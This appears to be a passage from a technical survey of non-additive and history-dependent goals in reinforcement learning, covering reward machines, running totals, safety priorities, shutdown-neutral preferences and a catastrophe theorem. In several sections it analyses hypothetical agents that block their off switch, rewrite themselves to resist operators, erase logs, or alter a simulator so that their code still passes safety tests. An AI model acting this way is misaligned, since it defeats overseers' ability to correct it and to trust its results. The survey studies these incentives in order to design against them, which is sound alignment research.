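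Knowing the kind of person is not enough either. Skalse and Abate assumed that the program knows the kind of person, the exact discount function, and how often the person takes each action in every situation in one environment, where every task ends after a limited number of steps. They proved that in nearly all such environments, whatever the true reward is, some other reward explains the behavior equally well but gives a different best policy for a machine with a constant discount factor γ. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives the next step relative to the present one.

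For example, suppose an action has one outcome today and another tomorrow, the alternative is worth 0, and the person gives tomorrow a weight of ½. If the outcomes are worth −4 today and 10 tomorrow, as with exercise, the action is worth 1 to them. If the outcomes are worth 3 today and −4 tomorrow, as with junk food, it is also worth 1, so the person would take the action equally often in both cases. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 should take the action in the first case, where it is worth 5, and avoid it in the second, where it is worth −0.6.

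The program could tell these cases apart by offering tomorrow's outcome on its own, but that would be a different environment. The problem also arises if the person and the machine discount at different constant rates. It is especially hard to avoid when the person discounts hyperbolically, because a machine that copied their discounting would also copy their time inconsistency.

### Correcting the judgment or learning it

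Designers can treat nonadditive judgments as mistakes and try to recover an additive goal behind them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores changing the raters so that they judge clips the way the program assumes. Another option is to include the bias in the program's model of the rater.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does something similar for people who interrupt a robot. Its hypothesis, based on the peak–end rule, is that the value of the robot's behavior peaked some time before the interruption and then fell. The program alternates between estimating when the peak occurred and fitting the values to that estimate.

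Alternatively, designers can accept the judgment as part of what people want and let the reward depend on earlier events. For the painful procedure, the machine would record the worst pain so far. The reward for each minute would be the change in the peak–end value, which is the negative of the average of the worst and latest pain levels. The table compares this with the other options after two minutes at level 8.

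| What the machine maximizes | First extra minute at level 4 | Each later minute at level 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted additive reward | +2 | +2 | It never stops |
| The peak–end value | +2 | 0 | It adds a minute and gains nothing by adding more |
| Minus the total pain | −4 | −4 | It stops at once |

The last row suits someone who wants to correct the raters, and the second suits someone who wants to follow their judgment. The first suits neither aim, because it comes from forcing the raters' judgment into a form that does not fit it.

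### Why behavior cannot settle the question

However much data a program has, it cannot learn from behavior alone whether people want mild endings or merely misjudge them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. We observe only the behavior, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because some planner produces that behavior from that reward.

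For the raters who chose the longer procedure, possible explanations include:

- They want a mild ending and choose accordingly.
- They want less total pain but judge it badly.
- They dislike mild endings and always choose the option they like less.
- They want nothing in particular and choose out of habit.

The third explanation negates both the planner and the reward in the first. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward, behaves as p would if given the negative of that reward. Then −p given −R behaves the same as p given R in every possible situation.

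Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simplicity does not rule out the last two explanations, although a scientist would normally reject them as contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program's length. An explanation by habit needs little more than a description of the behavior, so it is among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify when people misjudge things and by how much, but this is an informal argument, not a proof.

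Yet people regularly judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that designers have to supply these to the program. For example, one assumption might be that a choice based on a false memory is a mistake. Under that assumption, the cold-water choices would count as mistakes but the dinner choices would not.

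Asking people which of their choices they regard as mistakes can help, but the program still needs an assumption about when their answers are reliable. Those answers are also behavior, and they can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

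## Agents whose goals do not add up: designs and their consequences for alignment

If designers decide that a nonadditive judgment is part of what people want, they must give the agent a goal that breaks one of the usual axioms but that a learning algorithm can still handle. Researchers have developed designs that give up memorylessness, continuity, completeness or stationarity. The choice of design affects how much the agent has to remember and compute, and what it gains by avoiding shutdown, changing its records or restricting its own later choices.

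### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton with finitely many states that runs alongside the environment and tracks the part of the past that affects reward. Each transition in the environment may move the machine to a new state, and the reward depends on both the transition and the machine's move.

The plant owner's goal needs a machine with only two states, "not yet watered" and "watered". Let the discount factor be 5/6. Watering earns 0.6 if the plant has not been watered yet and −1.2 if it has. Leaving the plant alone earns nothing. The four histories then have these totals:

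- water, leave: 0.6
- leave, water: 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5
- leave, leave: 0
- water, water: 0.6 − 5/6 × 1.2 = −0.4

These are the owner's utilities minus 0.4, so they rank every lottery correctly.

If the agent can observe the machine's state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms work. But they have to learn what to do in every combination of environment state and machine state. A robot with ten errands, each done or not done, needs a machine with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

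A finite machine also cannot count without limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as equivalent to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Such a machine can check whether a robot has watered a plant at least three times, but if there is no limit on how long the robot runs, it can't check whether the robot has watered two plants equally often, because the difference between the two counts may exceed the number of states.

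### Running totals

A running total adds only one number to the state, though that number can grow without limit. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this number the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. The designer chooses its starting value, and each reward r then changes it from c to (c + r)/γ.

For example, suppose γ = ½ and the agent should earn a discounted total of 10. The stock starts at −10. If the agent then earns 4, the stock becomes (−10 + 4)/½ = −12. The agent now needs a discounted return of 12 from the next step onward, which equals the remaining 6 when discounted back to the start. The agent can plan from the stock alone, without a list of past rewards.

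With this addition, an agent can try to end up near a target, or keep several quantities near set levels, as an animal does with food and water. It can also maximize its average result over the worst 5% of cases. All these goals depend on how the total is distributed.

For tasks of limited length, Ávila Pires and colleagues identified two conditions that are necessary and sufficient for an agent to be able to find the best policy for such a goal by planning one step at a time. First, if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance selects the starting point. Second, multiplying all totals by γ must never reverse a preference.

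Suppose the goal is to maximize the expected value of f(x), where x is the final total including the initial stock. The condition on starting points always holds, and the condition on γ becomes

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some constant α. Minus the distance from zero, f(x) = −|x|, satisfies this with α = γ. An exponential utility does not satisfy it for any γ below 1, so an agent with a discounted exponential utility needs to know the date as well as its running total. Without discounting, the condition always holds, and a running total is enough for any f.

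In endless tasks, an agent may also put off its goal forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. It aims to maximize the probability that its total reward exceeds zero. Collecting the reward tomorrow is as good as collecting it today, so waiting one more step is always consistent with an optimal plan, and the agent may never collect it. Their guarantee for endless discounted tasks therefore requires that a small change in the total have only a proportionally small effect on its value.

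The method takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent has to learn a distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock, rather than one average per state. It can still work in a fairly complex setting. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and finish with whatever score, within a range, they specified through the starting stock.

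A target removes the incentive to accumulate ever more reward, but it creates other incentives. If a robot's goal is to deliver exactly five parcels and it has delivered six, it gains by taking one back. Suppose instead that its goal is to maximize the chance of delivering at least five, and it needs three more with one trip left. It will prefer a 10% chance of delivering three to the certainty of delivering two. Agents with thresholds may therefore take large risks when they fall behind.

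### Letting preferences determine the memory

In these designs, someone has to decide what the agent should remember. For tasks of limited length, Haskell (2026) derives the memory from the agent's preferences in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. These preferences rank combinations of a history and a plan, so they can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

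Haskell assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity at each date, but not independence. Dynamic consistency requires that one plan be at least as good as another now if it is at least as good in every state that may come next, given what will have happened by then. Under another axiom, more consumption today is better if the value of what follows stays the same. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply a recursive utility, in which one rule reduces the uncertain future to a single value, as in Epstein–Zin utility, and another combines that value with present consumption. Both rules can depend on the past, and neither needs to be linear.

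To shrink the memory, Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan that could follow both, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. The last condition lets the agent update the merged memory without going back to the full history. Haskell proved that no smaller memory supports this kind of recursive update for the same preferences.

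Under the peak–end rule, if a procedure will last at least one more minute, it does not matter whether the pain so far was 5 followed by 8 or 8 followed by 5, because the worst level is 8 either way and the last level is still to come. All histories with the same worst level can therefore share one memory state. If pain has whole-number levels from 0 to 10, this reduces about 26 billion possible ten-minute histories to 11 memory states.

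For other goals, the smallest memory may be the entire history, so the method does not guarantee a practical agent. It also requires complete preferences between different pasts, though no one can choose between them.

Because these preferences are dynamically consistent, the agent never wants to overrule its later choices. But it may want to control its experiences, since they affect how it will value things. For example, an agent that forms habits might refuse a luxury today so that it enjoys an ordinary meal more tomorrow.

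Under further conditions, Haskell separates memory that affects beliefs from memory that affects tastes. After three failed deliveries, a robot might expect more failures, or it might come to dislike failure more. A designer would usually want only the expectations to change, and the separation makes it possible to specify this.

### Strict priority for safety

Continuity implies that a large enough benefit can justify some small chance of disaster. Shakerinava and colleagues avoid this implication with an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of a specified unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries.

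Their work builds on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, a list of utilities can represent them. We compare two lotteries by the first utility on the list that differs between them and ignore the later ones. Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list must be. For Safety First, the list needs only two entries, the probability of safety and then the expected reward.

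Memorylessness again gives a recursive formula. Let s be the probability that the rest of the future is safe, and let w be its expected reward, counting unsafe futures as zero. If a safe step with reward r and discount factor γ comes first, the new pair is

(s, sr + γw).

For example, suppose a robot earns 10 now, then faces a 10% chance of disaster, and earns another 5 if it escapes. If γ = 1, then s = 0.9 and w = 4.5, so the pair is (0.9, 13.5). Any future with a 91% chance of safety is better, even if the robot earns nothing in it.

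In a route-planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues show that a robot that gives safety strict priority goes around an unsafe area. A robot with a fixed penalty for danger may take a shortcut through it, as may one whose limit on risk is above zero.

Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that in a finite environment, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal from every starting state, which keeps planning fairly simple. An agent that must keep an average within a limit may instead have to randomize, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. The proof assumes that every entry in the list is discounted, but the Safety First formula does not discount safety, so the theorem does not directly cover endless tasks with that axiom.

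Discounting safety would satisfy the theorem's assumption but change the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% chance of disaster 100 steps from now counts the same as a 0.37% chance now, so the agent would prefer it to a 0.5% chance of disaster now.

An agent that puts avoiding risk ahead of reward may never consider reward in practice, because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. Some algorithms allow a little slack in the higher-priority objective, but this can make the agent's preferences intransitive. Suppose an agent ignores differences in risk of up to one percentage point. Plan A has no risk and earns 0, plan B has a 0.8% risk and earns 1, and plan C has a 1.6% risk and earns 2. The agent prefers B to A and C to B because they earn more, but it prefers A to C because the difference in risk is too large to ignore.

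Strict priority also gives the agent no reason to stop making itself safer. It would give up all its other work to reduce a risk from one in a billion to one in two billion. If "unsafe" includes accidents that people cause, the agent may gain by controlling those people. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest a narrower first priority, which is to keep an AI system within a restricted environment. They also caution that strict priorities suit only objectives that people would never trade off, which may be uncommon.

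### No preference about when to shut down

An agent that adds up rewards usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can collect more reward if it keeps running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed removing this reason by giving up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between futures in which it is shut down at the same time.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between delivering 6 parcels in one hour and 12 in two hours, it would prefer 13 in two hours to 6 in one hour. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent would still have no preference after the extra parcel is added. Abel and Ho mention a similar idea in ethics, Ruth Chang's argument that people cannot always compare two experiences.

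Suppose a robot can leave its off switch alone or spend ten minutes blocking it.

| Action | Chance of running two hours | Parcels in one hour | Parcels in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10% | 6 | 12 |
| Block the switch | 90% | 5 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes the expected number of parcels will block the switch, because blocking it gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.4 parcels on average and leaving it alone gives 6.6. But for either length, leaving the switch alone gives more parcels. Thornley calls this relation timestep dominance, and an agent that respects it will not give up parcels at a given length to delay shutdown.

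When one action is better for short futures and another for long ones, the agent needs a further rule. In 2025 Thornley proved that, with some additional conditions, the proposal leads to an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent can be wasteful. Suppose it gives one-hour and two-hour futures equal weight, and can either make ordinary deliveries or start a project that yields nothing after one hour and 20 parcels after two. It values the project at 10 and the deliveries at 9, so it starts the project even if people will almost certainly shut it down after an hour.

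The agent may also disable its off switch without meaning to. If cutting the switch's cable saved time, the robot might deliver 7 parcels in one hour or 13 in two, and it would then prefer to cut the cable. So the proposal removes the incentive to resist shutdown to run longer, but designers must still penalize damage to the switch.

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they let others exploit the agent. Suppose it prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This works, but the agent now has to remember its past options, so giving up completeness makes its choices depend on history again.

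The same rule can also undermine the proposal. Suppose A and A− are short futures and B is a long one. After turning down A, the agent must choose B over A−, as if it preferred the longer future. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences would gain by filling the gaps in those preferences in advance, and could end up acting as if their preferences were complete. Sami Petersen replied with a choice rule meant to avoid exploitation without filling all the gaps. The choices an agent expects to face determine how much of its original neutrality between short and long futures remains.

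In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. The reward shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses futures of the same length over a series of episodes. The agent cannot tell which episode it is in, so it does best by choosing between lengths at random and pursuing its task well whichever length it gets. In small grid worlds, agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose each length almost equally often.

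Random choice is only indirect evidence that an agent lacks a preference. The agent might have learned to value an even mix of lengths, which is a complete preference. An agent with that goal could resist a person who made it certain that shutdown would happen at a particular time. To tell the two apart, designers would have to test whether the agent gives up something else it values to protect the mix.

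### Changing discount rates

An agent can also violate stationarity by discounting differently as time passes. In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that an agent with a separate list of discount weights at every date is time consistent if and only if each later list is proportional to the original one over the remaining dates. This extends Strotz's argument that only the relative weights of future dates matter.

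An agent can satisfy this condition and still become more patient. Suppose a reward at date t always has weight 1/t². The relative weights of two dates never change, so the agent keeps to its plans. But at date 100 about half of the remaining weight lies within the next 100 steps, and at date 10,000 about half lies within the next 10,000. Schemes with delayed rewards therefore become more attractive to the agent over time, and early tests may not reveal this.

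If the lists are not proportional, the agent will disagree with its later choices. The present-biased person described earlier could have 100 on day 100 or 110 on day 101. An agent with these preferences would pay up to 2.3 in advance to bind itself to wait, but when day 100 comes, it would pay up to 23.8 to break the commitment. Any restriction therefore has to be strong enough to resist the agent's later efforts to remove it.

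A capable machine might bind its later selves, as a person can with a savings account, by rewriting its own program, or by building a second system to enforce its plan and then protecting that system from its operators. Planning is also harder for such an agent because it has to predict each later choice using the weights that will apply then, but evaluate the result using its present weights. Lattimore and Hutter treated the agent's successive selves as players in a game and showed that the game has an equilibrium, a plan from which no self gains by deviating.

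Pitis suggests compromises for a machine that serves people with different discount factors. To limit how much the first day determines later ones, the machine could commit to a plan for N steps and then reset its history-dependent weights. In the earlier example of work and play, the person would play once every N days. This loses little because future rewards are discounted. Playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth more than working forever, whatever happens after that.

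Resetting the weights on a known date gives the machine a reason to bind itself just before that date. Pitis's other suggestion, historical discounting, avoids a sudden change by letting the influence of old weights fade. Suppose that over ten days the person comes to value occasional play as much as they once valued immediate play. If old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, the best plan under historical discounting is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every ten days. This plan lets later preferences have an effect, but by the first day's preferences it is worth 3.105, about 3% less than the 3.200 for the plan that those preferences rank highest.

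### Which kinds of goal can express more?

We might hope to find one language for goals that covers all the others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 such languages. One language covers another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison found several languages that each express something the others cannot, including these five:

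| Language | How it values a policy | A goal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with a finite memory | Water the plant exactly once |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the history meets a condition | Enter the storeroom eventually, however late |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step | Keep a factory's output high, whatever happens at first |
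| Nonlinear function of expected reward | A function of the expected discounted total | Deliver five parcels on average |
| Regularized reward | Expected reward minus a penalty on how the policy selects actions | Choose evenly among rock, paper and scissors |

The storeroom goal shows why a reward machine cannot replace temporal logic. Suppose a robot enters the storeroom with probability p each minute. If p is positive, however small, the robot will eventually enter with probability 1, but if p is zero it never will. The goal therefore makes all positive values of p equally good and p = 0 worse. With a finite reward machine and a constant discount factor below 1, the policy's value changes smoothly as p approaches zero, so if the policy had the same value for every positive p, it would also have that value at p = 0.

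*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* nevertheless describes reward machines as simply less expressive than temporal logic. The disagreement comes from considering different kinds of goals. If a goal is a condition that a history either meets or fails, temporal logic can state conditions on infinite histories that a reward machine cannot. But a reward machine can assign numbers and discount them, so it can rank policies by how much reward they earn and how soon.

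Some languages in the comparison, such as one that allows any ranking of policies, can express every goal that the languages below them can. But the researchers suspect that no algorithm can optimize goals in these languages efficiently in general, so a designer has to choose a language to suit the task. The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state of the environment, so it does not measure what an agent with a memory could achieve. It also excludes Thornley's proposal, because all 17 languages rank every pair of policies.

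### Promises and tampering with records

Goals about the past can represent obligations. Suppose a robot may or may not have promised on Monday to make a delivery on Friday. If Friday's observations are the same either way, a Markov reward is the same in both cases. A reward machine can record the promise in a "promised" state and deduct 10 for a missed delivery only in that state.

An additive reward can sometimes restrict how an agent achieves its ends without any memory of the past. If the latest transition shows that the agent has lied, the reward can deduct 10 for each lie. Memory is needed when whether an act is acceptable depends on earlier events, as with spending money that may have come from fraud.

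A badly designed memory can make an agent behave worse. Suppose any fraud moves a reward machine into a state where the agent's earnings no longer count. After one fraud, the agent has nothing to lose by committing more. Deducting reward separately for each fraud preserves the deterrent.

If a program calculates rewards from a stored record, the agent can also gain by changing the record. Erasing Monday's promise lets it avoid losing 10 in reward on Friday. An agent with an ordinary reward may tamper with a sensor for the same reason, but one false sensor reading changes only one reward, while a false record can change many. If an entry for fraud reduces the agent's reward by 1 a day for 100 days, erasing the entry can increase its total reward by up to 100.

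An agent has an incentive to erase the log when its rewards depend on the log rather than on what happened. An agent whose goal is to keep its promises gains nothing by erasing the log, because the promise would still be broken. But training on rewards from the log may not distinguish this goal from the goal of having a log that shows no broken promises. Designers can reduce the risk by calculating rewards from a record that the agent cannot alter, which Bowling and colleagues' framework allows.

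*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how similar tampering could become dangerous. Suppose a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Its scores improve while the risk of a severe blackout rises.

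### Does every behavior maximize some utility?

Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. The same construction works for any other policy. So if we know only that an agent maximizes some utility function over histories, we cannot predict that it will seek resources, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

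Shah's objection counts against arguments that any agent satisfying the expected utility axioms must be dangerous. History-dependent goals can still be useful to a designer, who chooses one particular goal and can work out what it implies.

Requiring additivity does not answer the objection either. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh noted, for any policy that picks one action in each state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. If the twitching robot receives a reward of 1 for every twitch, its goal is additive. Predicting behavior requires some other restriction, such as that the reward depend on results and not on the agent's own actions, or that one simple reward explain the agent's behavior in many environments.

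Agents trained to get results in varied environments may well have goals of this more predictable kind, but that is a claim about training and does not follow from the axioms. A short memory also makes a goal more predictable. An agent with a two-state reward machine can treat a second watering differently from the first, but it must treat the seventeenth and eighteenth alike if the machine is in the same state for both.

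### Fixed goals about outcomes

Marklund and colleagues restricted goals to outcomes and proved a result about how much information a safe goal must contain. In their model, the designer's true reward assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the designer gives the agent only an approximate reward. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that exactly maximizes the approximate reward.

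They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold V. This threshold is no higher than what the best policy would achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Doing nothing useful can therefore count as safe. To avoid catastrophe, the approximate reward must contain at least

D(V, b)/p

bits of information about the true one. Here b is a bound slightly above the expected true reward from maximizing a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. D measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V is from one that lands heads with probability b. And p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it aimed for.

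For example, if V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. The factor 1/p arises because most outcomes are impossible in any given environment, so the designer has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

That amount of data is manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, not to describe one completely. If safe outcomes are fairly common, identifying one takes only a few bits. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which no one has measured.

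The proof also assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the designer generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People's judgments usually follow broader patterns, and a designer who could use those patterns might need much less information.

The theorem assigns one number to a complete outcome, which may be a whole sequence of observations, without requiring that number to be a sum over steps. Being nonadditive therefore does not exempt reward machines and running totals from the theorem. It does not cover incomplete preferences or strict priorities, because a single number cannot represent them, but this does not prove that such goals are safe. It also does not cover goals about the agent's actions themselves, such as imitating what a person would do.

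Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting the agent can help. No matter how few bits the designer supplies, there is an approximate reward and a degree of restraint that together let the agent do better than it would with no information, unless the uninformed policies are all equally good in practice. Developers already restrain language models in this way when they keep a model close to its original behavior during further training or stop the training early.

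Another remedy they propose is to keep updating the goal as people respond to what the agent does. If each update replaces the agent's goal, the agent has the same reason to constrain its later self's choices that an agent with a changing discount rate has. If the agent instead treats people's responses as evidence about a fixed goal that it does not fully know, it has a reason to let the updates continue.
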